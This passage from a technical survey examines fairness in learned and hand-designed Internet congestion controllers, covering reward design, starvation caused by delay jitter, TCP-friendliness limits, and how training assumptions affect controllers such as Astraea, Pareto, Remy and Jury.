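The senders must all use the same utility function. For a related loss-based utility, Dong and colleagues prove that a network's owner can divide the link in any chosen ratio by giving senders different loss coefficients. On a 100 Mbps link, coefficients of 4/3 and 4 produce rates of 75 and 25 Mbps. This is useful inside a company's own network, but on the public Internet anyone can take a larger share by lowering their own coefficient.

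The senders must also measure the same congestion. A flow that crosses a faulty wireless link has a higher $L$ than its neighbours and settles at a lower rate. The utility contains no term for path length, and the theorem does not require equal RTTs. But a Vivace sender tests each rate for about one RTT, so a flow with a 10-millisecond RTT makes ten adjustments in the time that a flow with a 100-millisecond RTT makes one. The theorem describes the rates that flows eventually reach, and flows on real links may start and finish long before then. In emulation, Vivace flows with different RTTs share the link unevenly.

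Flows with equal RTTs do not always share a link fairly either. In *Contracts*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) ran two to eight flows of the same controller over emulated links of 24 to 96 Mbps, all with a base RTT of 40 milliseconds. Vivace, Allegro, a controller made by Remy and another learned controller, Indigo, all divided the link unfairly. Each run lasted one minute, which may have been too short for Vivace to converge, since the convergence plot in its paper covers nearly an hour. A user whose download takes a minute would still have received an unfair share.

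### A reward with equal rates at its optimum

Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, built equal sharing into the reward more directly. Most of them worked at Nvidia, which makes network hardware for data centres. Their reward for flow $i$ is

$$r_i = -\left(\text{target} - k_i\sqrt{x_i}\right)^2, \qquad k_i = \frac{RTT_i}{\text{base } RTT_i},$$

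where $x_i$ is the flow's sending rate and $k_i$ is its *RTT inflation*, the factor by which queueing has lengthened its round trip. All flows have the same target.

The highest possible reward is zero, which a flow receives when $k_i\sqrt{x_i}$ equals the target. If all flows through a congested switch have the same inflation $k$, each flow's best rate is $(\text{target}/k)^2$, which is the same for every flow. If the flows also fill the link, each of the $N$ flows gets $1/N$ of it.

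The reward also pushes unequal flows toward equal rates. Suppose the target is 1, the RTT inflation is 1.4, and flows A and B send at 0.9 and 0.1 of the link's capacity. The product of the inflation and the square root of the rate is 1.33 for A, so it should slow down, and 0.44 for B, so it should speed up. Both settle at 0.5. With $N$ flows, each one's rate falls as more join, so the inflation must rise in proportion to $\sqrt N$ to keep the product at the target. Four flows settle at twice the base RTT and 100 flows at ten times.

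Proving that flows reach equal rates does not prove that they fill the link. With a target of 0.5, two flows that each use a quarter of the link create no queue, so their inflation is 1 and both get the maximum reward while half the link is idle. The target therefore has to be high enough, given the number of flows, to fill the link.

Tessler and colleagues justify the assumption of equal inflation by noting that in a congested data centre the queueing delay is far larger than the delay of the empty path. This makes the flows' RTTs similar, but inflation is the RTT divided by the base RTT, so the base RTTs must be similar too. If a queue adds 40 microseconds to two paths with base RTTs of 10 and 40 microseconds, the inflations are 5 and 2. The reward then favours the longer path by a factor of $(5/2)^2$, or 6.25.

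A fixed point describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, and training may not find it. Tessler and colleagues trained their controller in simulation with two, four and eight senders and tested it with many more. With 128 flows, the slowest flow got 95% of the fastest flow's rate. This fell to 70% with 1,024 flows, 44% with 4,096 and 29% with 8,192. The reward was the same throughout, so the decline looks like a generalisation failure. They also trained a controller on the same reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With 128 flows, the PPO controller used 1% of the link, and the slowest flow got 26% of the fastest flow's rate.

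### One large competitor or several small ones

Tessler and colleagues took this indirect route because, as they point out, a flow cannot estimate how fairly a link is being shared. *Contracts* gives the example of a sender transmitting at 1 Mbps over a full 4 Mbps link. In one case, three other flows send 1 Mbps each, so everyone has a fair share. In the other, a single flow sends the remaining 3 Mbps, and a fair share would be 2 Mbps. If that flow times its packets exactly as the three flows did together, the first sender sees the same delays, losses and acknowledgements in both cases. Any fixed rule for turning observations into a sending rate then gives the same rate both times, so it must be wrong at least once. A larger neural network or a longer history does not help, because the observations do not contain the missing information.

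Senders get around this by following a common rule that links their rate to the congestion they measure, which Agarwal and colleagues call a *contract*. Under TCP Reno, a classic controller that follows Jacobson and Karels's rule, a flow's rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{loss rate}}$. If a 3 Mbps Reno flow and a 1 Mbps Reno flow measure the same loss rate, the rule gives both the same target, so at least one must change its rate. Neither needs to know how many flows there are. The Nvidia reward sets up such a contract, with the rate proportional to one over the square of the inflation.

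Even when a reward includes fairness, as Astraea's does, training still has to find a workable contract, and the reward may not favor one that tolerates noise over one that doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues queried Astraea's neural network to find the combinations of rate and delay at which it keeps its window unchanged. The rate fell almost linearly as delay rose, and reached zero at a fixed delay. Low rates, such as those from 0.1 to 1 Mbps, therefore all fell within a narrow range of delays just below that point. When four Astraea flows shared an emulated 10 Mbps link, the emulator's ordinary timing noise was enough to starve some of them. Agarwal and colleagues consider this avoidable. A contract with the rate proportional to one over the delay would spread the low rates over a wider range of delays, but queues would be longer when each flow's share is small.

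### Properties that conflict

A contract works only among senders that follow it. *Axiomatizing Congestion Control* (Zarchy, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) proves limits on how whole classes of controllers can compete with existing TCP flows. It defines eight measurable properties: link use, speed in taking up spare capacity, loss, fairness between copies of the same controller, stability, tolerance of random loss, friendliness to Reno, and delay. In its model, senders share one link, adjust their windows once per RTT and all detect a loss at the same moment.

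One result is that a controller that reacts only to loss cannot at once use the link fully, take up spare capacity quickly and be friendly to Reno. For example, a controller may add $\alpha$ packets to its window per round trip, multiply the window by $\beta$ after a loss, and share a link with a Reno flow, with losses every $T$ round trips.

Between losses the controller's window grows by $\alpha T$, which must make up for the last cut. If the window peaks at $W$, then $(1-\beta)W = \alpha T$. The window climbs steadily from $\beta W$ to $W$, so its average is

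$$\frac{1+\beta}{2}\,W = \frac{\alpha T(1+\beta)}{2(1-\beta)}.$$

For Reno, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1/2$, the average is $3T/2$. Dividing Reno's average by the other controller's gives

$$\frac{3(1-\beta)}{\alpha(1+\beta)}.$$

When the other controller is also Reno, the ratio is 1. To use at least 90% of a link that has almost no buffer, a controller must cut its window by no more than 10% after a loss, so $\beta = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 1$, Reno's average window is 16% of its competitor's.

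Zarchy and colleagues prove that no other loss-based controller with the same speed and link use can guarantee Reno more than this. The controller in the example already grows as slowly and backs off as far as those two requirements allow, which makes losses as rare as possible for Reno. Zarchy and colleagues also compared the formula with emulated tests of Scalable TCP, which cuts its window by an eighth. The formula gives 0.2, and Reno's average rate in the tests was between 0.22 and 0.48 times that of its competitors.

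Tolerance of random loss makes the conflict much worse. A controller that ignores loss below some threshold keeps increasing its window while Reno repeatedly halves its own, and Reno's guaranteed share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the link's capacity plus its buffer. The model leaves out controllers that set a rate instead of a window, such as Allegro and Vivace, so the exact bound does not cover them, but the mechanism does not depend on that difference.

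Reacting to delay avoids some of these limits, but it can let Cubic starve the sender, which Vivace's designers tried to prevent. Zarchy and colleagues prove that if a controller always slows down once the RTT exceeds some multiple of its minimum, a loss-based competitor can push it down to almost nothing on a link with a deep enough buffer. The competitor fills the buffer and doesn't slow down as delay rises, so the delay never falls far enough for the other flow to speed up. A designer who rewards strict delay limits is therefore also choosing a controller that will lose to Cubic on such links. Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet*, warn that requiring all controllers to be TCP-friendly would greatly constrain new ones, while partial compliance could leave flows with very unequal bandwidth.

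### How delay jitter can starve a flow

Flows that use identical controllers can also share a link unfairly when their delay measurements differ. Packets also wait outside the bottleneck queue. For example, Wi-Fi hardware holds acknowledgements back and releases them in batches, and a busy operating system may run the sending program late. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) proved that this jitter can starve a flow under any controller that settles into a narrow enough band of delay.

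Many controllers settle this way because their designers want short queues and steady rates. Vegas, a hand-designed controller from 1994, tries to keep a few packets in the queue. Four packets of 1,500 bytes take 0.5 milliseconds to drain on a 96 Mbps link and 0.05 milliseconds on a 960 Mbps link. A measurement error of 0.45 milliseconds can therefore change a Vegas flow's rate tenfold. Jitter on Wi-Fi can reach tens of milliseconds.

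The proof shows that controllers other than Vegas can have this problem too. It starts with an infinite list of link speeds, each at least 100 times the one before. On each link, the controller settles at a delay between the base RTT and a maximum that is the same for every link. Because there are infinitely many speeds and the range of delays is limited, two of the speeds, say 10 and 1,000 Mbps, must produce almost the same delay.

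Now suppose two flows share a single link of 1,010 Mbps. One starts in the state it would have reached alone on the slow link, and the other starts in the state it would have reached alone on the fast link. A little jitter on each path can give each flow exactly the delays it would have had alone. A deterministic controller that receives the same measurements makes the same decisions, so one flow stays at 10 Mbps and the other at 1,000 Mbps, however long they run. The factor of 100 between the two original link speeds was arbitrary, so the ratio between the flows' rates can be made as large as desired. The construction works whenever the jitter can exceed twice the width of the band in which the delay settles.

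For Vivace, Arun and colleagues calculate that the band is at most a twentieth of the base RTT. They ran two Vivace flows over an emulated 120 Mbps link with a base RTT of 60 milliseconds, and delivered one flow's acknowledgements only at multiples of 60 milliseconds. That flow got 9.9 Mbps and the other got 99.4 Mbps. They needed such coarse jitter partly because their emulator added noise to both flows.

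Random loss can also make Allegro flows share a link unfairly. On a similar link, one of two Allegro flows had 2% random loss, well below the 5% that Allegro tolerates. That flow got 10.3 Mbps and the other got 99.1 Mbps. When both flows had 2% loss, they shared the link fairly, and a single flow with 2% loss filled the link. Testing one flow, or two flows under identical conditions, would not have revealed the problem.

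When one receiver acknowledged packets in groups of four, the flows' speeds also differed under Reno and Cubic, but only by factors of 2.7 and 3.2, respectively. Reno and Cubic windows swing widely, and when the faster flow cuts back, the slower one has time to grow.

The theorem proves that a harmful pattern of jitter exists but doesn't estimate how common such patterns are. It also doesn't rule out several remedies. If the designer knows the range of rates in advance, a controller can space them out over the available delays. Arun and colleagues calculated that, with 10 milliseconds of jitter and a maximum delay of 100 milliseconds, such a controller could cover roughly a thousandfold range of rates and keep any two flows' rates within a factor of two of each other. A controller could also vary its delay by more than the jitter. In a post for APNIC, Arun wrote that every delay-limiting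 controller he knew of settled into a narrow band of delays, but that the theorem might not apply to one that didn't.

*FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presents such a controller, designed by hand. FRCC flows use delay to agree on a fraction of the link instead of a rate. The target fraction is the jitter allowance divided by the queueing delay, capped at 1. With an allowance of 10 milliseconds, a delay of 40 milliseconds gives a target of a quarter of the link. If a flow misreads that delay by up to 10 milliseconds, its target is still between a fifth and a third, whether the link carries 10 Mbps or 10,000. Each flow also estimates the link's capacity by briefly sending enough extra packets to change the delay by more than the jitter, and compares its current fraction with the target.

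Under some simplifying assumptions, Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how unfair FRCC can be with worst-case jitter, and their results in emulation closely match that limit. The proof requires every flow to run FRCC and the buffer to be large enough to avoid loss. They did not design FRCC to share a link with Cubic.

### Which failures a better reward could remove

Aurora's reward does not favor equal rates between two Aurora flows. A better reward could fix this, because Vivace and the Nvidia controller show that a reward with its optimum at equal rates can be defined from one flow's own statistics. The designer would still have to train the controller with several flows and over a wide range of conditions. Astraea's starvation on slow links also looks fixable by rewarding a controller for sharing well under noise at low rates.

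Agarwal and colleagues note in *Contracts* that Remy's controllers and those trained by reinforcement learning choose their windows from moving averages of past signals. They argue that such rules cannot produce the deliberate swings in delay that a flow needs to escape starvation caused by jitter. If they are right, a new reward cannot fix the problem unless the designer also changes what the controller observes and how it acts.

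When the competitors run a different controller, the reward can only determine where the learned controller falls on the trade-offs that Zarchy and colleagues describe. No end-to-end controller, learned or not, can always find its equal share among flows that follow no common rule, because one flow taking a large share can look the same as several flows taking small ones. Routers can supply the missing information. Arun and colleagues suggest that explicit congestion marks from routers, which a sender cannot confuse with jitter or random loss, may prevent starvation among flows that respond to them. Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2024) propose Recursive Congestion Shares, in which the network allocates bandwidth regardless of which controllers the flows use.

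## Simulations that vary the designer's assumptions one at a time

A designer who has settled on a reward still has to describe the network that the controller will train on, and some part of that description is always wrong. In 2014 Sivaraman and colleagues measured how much different errors hurt performance. They used Remy, the program that searches for a table of sending rules, to produce controllers for networks they had deliberately misdescribed. Designers could guard against errors about link speed, round-trip time and topology with little loss of performance. Errors about the other senders did more damage, and guarding against them also reduced performance.

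### Separating a wrong assumption from a weak controller

When a learned controller fails a test, the fault may lie in the reward, the training procedure, or a mismatch between training and test conditions. Sivaraman and colleagues held the reward and the procedure fixed. For each question, they had Remy design several controllers from different descriptions of the network, some accurate and some not, and ran them all on the same simulated network. Any large difference in score then had to come from the descriptions.

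The ideal comparison would use the best possible controller for each description. Nobody knows a practical way to compute one, and no efficient algorithm can solve the general problem. The paper therefore uses Remy's controllers instead, calling them "tractable attempts at optimal". Most stopped improving within five days on an 80-core machine.

To check the stand-in, Sivaraman and colleagues defined a hypothetical "omniscient" controller that is given every link speed and the moment each sender starts or stops. It immediately gives each active sender the rate that maximises the sum of the logarithms of throughput, and it never builds a queue. They then simulated two senders that switched on and off on a 32 Mbps link with a 150-millisecond RTT, exactly matching the description given to Remy. Remy's controller came within 5% of the omniscient controller's throughput and within 10% of its delay.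 The search left little room for improvement, at least on this simple network, so a much larger gap on a similar network probably comes from an error in the description.

Remy trains controllers in its own simulator, but all the tests ran in ns-2, which other researchers had developed independently and much earlier. A controller that had only learned to exploit a quirk of Remy's simulator would probably have done badly in ns-2.

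### Errors about the link

For the link-speed experiment, Remy designed four controllers, each for a different range of speeds centred on about 32 Mbps. The narrowest range was twofold, from 22 to 44 Mbps. The others were tenfold, hundredfold and thousandfold, and the widest ran from 1 to 1,000 Mbps. Every network had two senders and an RTT of 150 milliseconds.

Between 22 and 44 Mbps, the thousandfold controller came within 3% of the specialist's throughput, though its queueing delay was 46% higher. It also matched or outperformed Cubic at every speed from 1 to 1,000 Mbps, even when the routers helped Cubic by queueing flows separately and dropping packets early. The specialist's score fell once the link speed left its range. Winstein and Balakrishnan had seen the same decline with a controller designed for exactly 15 Mbps, which was the best available in a narrow band around that speed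 but deteriorated rapidly outside it. A designer who is unsure of the link speed can therefore train over a wide range with little loss in performance, whereas training for a narrow range may greatly reduce performance if the actual speed falls outside it.

The RTT experiment used a 33 Mbps link and tested RTTs from 1 to 300 milliseconds. A controller trained at exactly 150 milliseconds did well from 50 to 250 milliseconds but failed badly below 50. A controller trained on RTTs from 145 to 155 milliseconds largely avoided this problem, and did about as well over the whole tested range as one trained on 50 to 250 milliseconds.

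The paper doesn't explain why ten milliseconds of variety helped so much. One plausible reason is underspecification. Many rule tables may score equally well at exactly 150 milliseconds, and a little variety may be enough to eliminate those that depend on that value. The experiment tested one RTT at a time, so it doesn't show how a short path and a long path would share a link.

The topology experiment used two links in a row, each with a delay of 75 milliseconds and a speed between 10 and 100 Mbps. One flow crossed both links and competed with a different flow on each. Remy designed one controller for this network and another for a single link with a delay of 150 milliseconds and two senders. On the flow that crossed both links, the controller designed for a single link got 17% less throughput on average than the one designed for two links, but still 7.2 times as much as Cubic. The other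 two flows performed almost the same under either design. The simplified model had one bottleneck instead of two, but two flows shared each bottleneck in both networks, which may partly explain why the loss was so small.

### Errors about the number of senders

Sivaraman and colleagues trained five controllers on a 15 Mbps link with an RTT of 150 milliseconds. The maximum number of senders in training was 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100, depending on the controller. They then tested each controller with 1 to 100 senders, once with a buffer of 5 BDP and once with a buffer that never overflowed.

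The controller trained for one or two senders failed with 100 senders. With the unlimited buffer, it built very long queues. With the 5 BDP buffer, it caused so many losses that more than half of the packets sent were retransmissions, which the paper compares to the congestion collapse of the 1980s.

A rule that works reasonably for two senders can fail badly with 100. The path holds about 188 packets of 1,500 bytes without queueing. If two senders each add one packet to their windows in the same round trip, the load rises by about 1% of the BDP, but if 100 senders do so, it rises by more than half the BDP. A sender's own statistics don't indicate beforehand how many others will do the same.

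A controller trained for up to 100 senders came close to the omniscient one over most of the range, but it lost throughput when there were only a few senders. To avoid overloading a link that many senders share, a controller has to take up spare capacity slowly, which leaves capacity unused when the link is nearly empty. Widening the range of link speeds had caused almost no loss of throughput. The slides that Sivaraman and colleagues presented list the need for precision about the number of senders among the main results.

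### Training with and without TCP

The experiment on competitors used a 10 Mbps link with an RTT of 100 milliseconds and a 250-kilobyte buffer, which can add up to 200 milliseconds of queueing delay. Remy designed two controllers for links of 9 to 11 Mbps, so the design assumptions about the link were almost exact. The "TCP-naive" controller trained only against copies of itself. The "TCP-aware" controller trained against a copy of itself in half of its scenarios and against a simulated TCP sender much like NewReno, a refinement of Reno, in the other half.

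When each controller competed with its own copies, the naive one had about the same throughput as the aware one but 55% lower queueing delay. Preparing for TCP therefore increased the queueing delay on a link where there was no TCP.

The ranking reversed when the controllers competed with NewReno. NewReno took part of the naive controller's fair share, whereas the aware controller got its full share of about 5 Mbps. The aware controller's throughput was 36% higher than the naive one's, so the naive controller got roughly a quarter less, a substantial loss but far from starvation. The aware controller's queueing delay was also 37% lower, and NewReno's packets spent less time in the queue when competing with it.

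The naive controller and the aware one were each a good answer to the scenarios in their training. Suppose a sender measures 50 milliseconds of queueing delay. If the other sender is a copy, the best response is to slow down, because the copy will slow down as well and the queue will drain. If the other sender is NewReno, the best response to the same delay is the opposite, because NewReno keeps speeding up until the buffer overflows and would take any capacity the sender gave up.

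Remy's rules map a few running statistics to an action. When those statistics don't identify the competitor, a rule has to compromise between the best responses to each of the two competitors, weighted by how often each appeared in training. The aware controller therefore holds its rate at delays where the naive one would back off. When two aware controllers share a link, both hold their rates, and the queue stays longer than either needs. Even with a longer search for a better rule table, the two sets of training scenarios would still require different responses.

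The buffer in this experiment held only 2 BDP. With a deeper buffer, the naive controller might have lost much more, as in the theorem by Zarchy and colleagues about strictly delay-limited senders. Their proof also shows why the loss-based sender doesn't yield. Because that sender ignores delay, it treats a link with a full buffer like a faster link with no buffer, and it must keep its window large to count as using the link well.

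Sivaraman and colleagues also tested each controller against a TCP flow that switched on after 5 seconds and off after 10. The aware controller kept a longer queue than the naive one when it was alone but a shorter queue while TCP was present, so it was not simply the more aggressive of the two. They did not trace which rules produced this behaviour.

The reward probably mattered here as well. The 2014 paper describes its objective as a sum over all connections, so starving the TCP sender lowers the score, which it would not do under Aurora's one-flow reward. The controller the search produced shared the link about equally.

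A last experiment replaced TCP with a second learned controller that had a different objective. One type of sender weighted throughput ten times as heavily as delay, and the other did the reverse. When Remy designed them separately and they shared a 10 Mbps link, the delay-sensitive sender had much longer delays than when it shared the link only with its own type. When Remy designed the two together, the delay-sensitive sender got both lower delay and higher throughput. Sivaraman and colleagues had suspected that no design could help, since both types wait in the same queue. They attribute the improvement to the senders switching on and off at different times. Designing the two together also lowered the throughput-sensitive sender's throughput, even on links with no delay-sensitive sender.

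In these experiments, the errors that were hard to repair were wrong assumptions about the other senders. A link's speed and length stay the same whatever the controller does, so the controller can measure the effects of its actions and adjust. Other senders react, and the effects of an action depend on how many of them there are and which rules they follow. A single-sender training setup like Aurora's therefore leaves out the part of the network where wrong assumptions did the most harm.

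### How far the results hold

The simulations were deliberately simple, mostly with two or three flows, and the competing TCP was an older design than Cubic. Varying one assumption at a time shows how much each error reduces performance by itself, but not what happens when several coincide. The paper does not settle whether one controller could outperform hand-designed ones across wide ranges of speeds, delays, topologies and numbers of senders at once. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn in their slides that Remy is only a proxy for an optimal learner, and that a better learner might overturn their negative results.

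Results from a different learner have since weakened one of the positive results. In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train controllers like Aurora on three increasingly wide sets of network conditions, and tested each on conditions from its own set. The controllers' advantage over BBR shrank rapidly as the set widened. Even where they did better than BBR on average, they did worse in a substantial fraction of the tests. Xia and colleagues suggest that when training conditions are drawn at random from a very wide set, successive batches can differ so much that they change the controller in conflicting ways.

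Training on a narrow range of conditions did not solve the problem, since a controller trained on the conditions in Aurora's paper did much worse than BBR on recorded cellular and wired traces. Xia and colleagues repeatedly searched for the conditions in which the controller trailed a hand-designed one by the most and added those to the training, which improved congestion control by 14 to 24% over ordinary training. So Remy's search may handle a thousandfold range of link speeds on a two-sender link with little loss of performance, but we cannot assume the same of reinforcement learning over broader sets of conditions.

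The finding on RTT has held up better. *RayNet* (2023) tested another reinforcement-learning controller outside its training range and found that an unfamiliar propagation delay affected performance less than an unfamiliar bandwidth. There are exceptions at the extremes. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that its controller, Aurora, performed poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond because real packet processing added about a millisecond of noise that the training simulator lacked. Moving from one simulator to another, as the 2014 study did, would not necessarily expose such a fault. Astraea, another exception, was trained on a variety of RTTs but still shares bandwidth less fairly just beyond them.

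Yan, Ma and colleagues (2018) give some support for using simple network models in *Pantheon*. They ran about a dozen controllers, including the hundredfold controller from the 2014 study, on real Internet paths and on emulated links with only five settings. After they tuned the settings to each path, the emulated throughput and delay were within 17% of the real values on average. On one wired path to China, an emulator with only the link speed set correctly was off by 212%. Adding the propagation delay reduced the error to 190%, then adding the buffer size reduced it to 32%, and adding random loss reduced it to 18%. A simple model can therefore be accurate if its few settings are right. Buffer size made the largest difference on that path, but the 2014 study did not test what happens when the designer is wrong about it.

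Later controllers have also been unprepared for a different competitor. Mazilu and colleagues observed that Astraea, whose reward penalises latency, shrinks its window as Cubic fills the buffer, much as the naive controller yielded to NewReno. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which two fairness strategies tuned for competition between Aurora flows led Aurora to take more bandwidth when Cubic backed off.

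Hand-designed controllers have eased the trade-off between low delay and a fair share against TCP by trying to identify the competing traffic. Arun and Balakrishnan's *Copa* (2018) describes a controller that normally keeps queues short. Copa flows nearly empty the queue once every five round trips. If a Copa sender doesn't detect this, it treats the unemptied queue as a sign of another kind of traffic and switches to a more competitive mode.

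Goyal, Narayan and colleagues, in *Elasticity Detection* (2020), found that Copa often switched wrongly and ended up 54% below its fair share against TCP flows. Their own method, Nimbus, makes the sender's rate rise and fall about five times a second and checks whether the competing traffic responds. The sender estimates that traffic from its own statistics. If it sends at rate $S$ through a busy link of capacity $\mu$ and its data arrives at rate $R$, the rest of the traffic is

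$$z = \mu\,\frac{S}{R} - S.$$

For example, if a sender transmits at 50 Mbps into a 100 Mbps link and 40 Mbps arrives, the competing traffic $z$ is 75 Mbps. If $z$ oscillates at the sender's frequency, the competitors are adjusting to the available capacity, and the sender competes as Cubic would. Otherwise, the sender keeps the queue short. Nimbus classified the traffic correctly at least 85% of the time, and a controller built on it came within 10% of its fair share against TCP.

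This takes several seconds of measurement, so it suits long transfers. It also detects only whether competing senders adjust to capacity, so it can't distinguish Cubic from a sender that tries to keep queues short. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that Nimbus may compete with such a sender when it could have kept the delay low. The TCP-aware controller also caused unnecessary delay when it ran among its own copies.

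## Retraining with fairness in the objective

If a controller takes more than its fair share of a link because its reward leaves out the other flows, retraining it with a reward that includes them should fix the problem. Several groups have tried to train fairer controllers, and their results can help test whether the reward is the cause. But retraining rarely changes only the reward. A fairness term has no effect on a flow that trains alone, so a designer who adds the term must also add competing flows, and often changes the controller's inputs too. If the new controller shares the link fairly, any of these changes could be the reason.

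### Astraea and a reward for the whole link

In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) first measured how unfairly existing controllers shared bandwidth. They ran three Aurora flows on an emulated 80 Mbps link with an RTT of 60 milliseconds and a buffer of 8 BDP. One flow took the whole link and the other two got nothing. An Aurora flow competing with Cubic flows on a 100 Mbps link got 10 to 60 times the throughput of the average Cubic flow, and so did BBR. Liao and colleagues attribute Aurora's unfairness to its reward.

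Liao and colleagues also tried to improve Vivace without changing its reward. On a path with an RTT of 120 milliseconds, three Vivace flows had barely reached equal rates when they ended. A larger initial step size fixed this, but at an RTT of 12 milliseconds the same setting made the rates so unstable that the flows barely converged. The researchers concluded that designers should stop adjusting single-flow objectives and directly reward the properties they want.

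Their own controller, Astraea, trains with two to five flows on one emulated link. The flows start at random times, have different RTTs and all run the same neural network. They also all receive the same reward:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{thr} - 0.02\,R_{lat} - R_{loss} - 0.02\,R_{fair} - 0.01\,R_{stab}.$$

The throughput term $R_{thr}$ is the combined throughput of all the flows divided by the link's capacity. The latency term grows with the average delay once it exceeds a small allowance, and the loss term is the average ratio of lost data to throughput. For fairness, the training program averages each flow's throughput over the last five intervals of 30 milliseconds, and divides the standard deviation of these averages by their total:

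$$R_{fair} = \frac{1}{\sum_i x_i}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}.$$

The stability term $R_{stab}$ measures how much each flow's throughput varied over the same five intervals.

Suppose two flows fill a 100 Mbps link. If they split it into 90 and 10 Mbps, $R_{fair}$ is 0.4, which lowers Astraea's reward by 0.008, while an even split has no penalty. The penalty is small, equal to the reward for using 8% of the link's capacity. It is still enough to make the even split score higher, because Astraea's reward counts the flows' combined throughput, which is the same for both splits. Under Aurora's reward, a flow scores higher when it takes bandwidth from the other. Astraea's reward therefore differs in two ways, and the explicit fairness term may matter less than the use of combined throughput.

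Liao and colleagues chose the standard deviation over Jain's index because the index hardly changes near an even split. If two flows move from 50/50 to 60/40, the index falls only from 1 to 0.96, while $R_{fair}$ rises from 0 to 0.1. With Jain's index, removing the last differences between flows would add little to the reward.

A sender on a real network could not calculate most of this reward, but Astraea uses it only during training. Training involves two neural networks. One, the *actor*, is the controller, and it is the only one that senders run after training. Its inputs are the flow's own throughput, delay, loss, window and packets in flight, mostly expressed as ratios. The other, the *critic*, predicts how much reward will follow from an action, and the training program uses these predictions to improve the actor. The critic also receives the link's capacity, base delay and buffer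 size, the number of flows, and the highest and lowest throughput among them.

The trained actor shares the link by following a contract between rate and delay, which Agarwal and colleagues later recovered from it. When Liao and colleagues plotted the actor's output for different rates and delays, a flow with little bandwidth tolerated more delay than a flow with a lot. In a shared queue, the larger flow therefore shrinks its window while the smaller flow increases its own. (One sentence in their paper gives the opposite relation, but that would make the flows' rates diverge, and it conflicts with the rest of their analysis.)

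In the main test, three flows joined a 100 Mbps link at 40-second intervals, and Astraea's average Jain's index was 0.991. After a flow arrived or left, the rates took an average of 0.41 seconds to settle, compared with 1.5 seconds for Orca and 3.4 for Vivace. Astraea's index was also above 0.95 on links of 20 to 200 Mbps with RTTs of 30 to 200 milliseconds, somewhat beyond its training range. It also shared bandwidth well among far more flows than it was trained with.

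These figures may overstate Astraea's fairness. Mazilu and colleagues noticed that the configuration files published with Astraea turn on fair queueing, in which the router itself divides the link equally. Almost any controller would look fair on such a link. When they tested Astraea without fair queueing, it still shared the link very well, but only within its training range.

Even with that correction, Astraea shares bandwidth far more fairly than Aurora did in the same paper. But Liao and colleagues changed the reward, the number of flows in training, the link speeds, the inputs and the training algorithm all at once. Their results show that the changes work together, but not which one Aurora was missing. They did vary the weight on fairness, and found that Jain's index stayed high for weights from 0.05 to 0.35. The lowest weight they plotted was 0.01, and a test at zero would have been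 more informative.

### Pareto and a second flow in training

Pareto, a controller from 2022, provides a comparison in which the reward stays fixed. In *Pareto*, Emara, Wang and colleagues trained it in three stages with the same reward. That reward depends on changes in the flow's own delivery rate, delay and loss, and has no fairness term. In the first stage, the flow was alone on links of constant bandwidth. In the second, it was still alone, but the bandwidth of some links changed every five seconds. The third stage added a second flow running the same neural network. The training program updated the network using both flows' pooled experience and gave the new version to both.

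Emara and colleagues then tested the versions from before and after the third stage on a 50 Mbps link. With the earlier version, a new flow did not get a fair share of the link when another was already running. With the later version, the older flow slowed down, the newer one sped up, and both settled at about 22 Mbps. Three flows also shared the link fairly, although no more than two had shared a link in training. Across tests with two to five flows, Jain's index was at least 125% higher for the final version than for the first-stage version.

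Much of Pareto's unfairness had therefore come from its training alone, not from a missing fairness term. Emara and colleagues suggest that the pooled experience helped the network distinguish which flow had caused a delay. A flow probably caused a rise in delay if it had just increased its own rate, but a competitor is the more likely cause if the flow had not changed its rate.

The form of the reward may also have helped. It measures a change in delivery rate relative to the rate itself, so a flow that goes from 10 to 12 Mbps gets nine times as much reward from the increase as one that goes from 90 to 92. When the same queue delays both flows, the slower one has a stronger incentive to speed up. Solo training used the same formula, but each flow ran alone, so the formula could not affect how flows shared a link.

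The evidence for Pareto is narrower than that for Astraea. Most of the tests used an RTT of 90 milliseconds. Each test lasted about 30 seconds, and Emara and colleagues repeated it only three times. The flows that shared bandwidth well all ran Pareto, so the results provide little evidence about how Pareto shares bandwidth with Cubic.

### Jury and a fixed rule for dividing the link

Astraea and Pareto both learn how to share bandwidth, but what they learn may not carry over to links unlike those they were trained on. In *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*, Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained Astraea on links of up to 100 Mbps and found that three flows shared a 100 Mbps link almost perfectly but a 350 Mbps link badly. They attribute the poor sharing to Astraea's inputs, which include the highest throughput the flow has reached, in absolute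 terms. On a faster link, this input takes values that the neural network never received in training.

To fix this, Tian and colleagues removed that input, along with the ratio of current to highest throughput, and retrained Astraea. The new version could hardly learn to converge, even on the training links. Without these inputs, the controller had too little information to distinguish a flow with most of the link from one with very little, and fairness requires the two to respond differently to the same delay. The reward still penalised an uneven split, so the experiment shows that a fairness term is not enough if the controller lacks the information needed to act fairly.

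Their new controller, Jury, avoids the dilemma by moving fairness out of the neural network. The network's inputs are only the change in RTT and the change in loss rate from one interval to the next. Flows in the same queue should have similar values for both, whatever their rates. The network therefore gives them similar outputs, and these are not rate changes but a range of possible ones, with a midpoint $\mu$ and a radius $\delta$. A fixed formula then picks a point in the range for each flow:

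$$\text{adjustment} = \mu + (1 - 2s)\,\delta,$$

where $s$ is the flow's estimated share of the link. A flow with almost no bandwidth gets a value near the top of the range, and a flow with nearly all of it gets a value near the bottom.

Each flow estimates $s$ from what happens when it changes its own sending rate. Suppose two flows fill a link, with A holding 90% of it and B 10%. If B sends 10% more, its throughput rises by 8.9%, because it displaces A's packets. If A sends 10% more, its throughput rises by only 0.9%, because most of the packets it could displace are its own. In general, if a flow multiplies its sending rate by $a$ and its throughput changes by a factor of $g$, its share is

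$$s = \frac{a - g}{g\,(a - 1)}.$$

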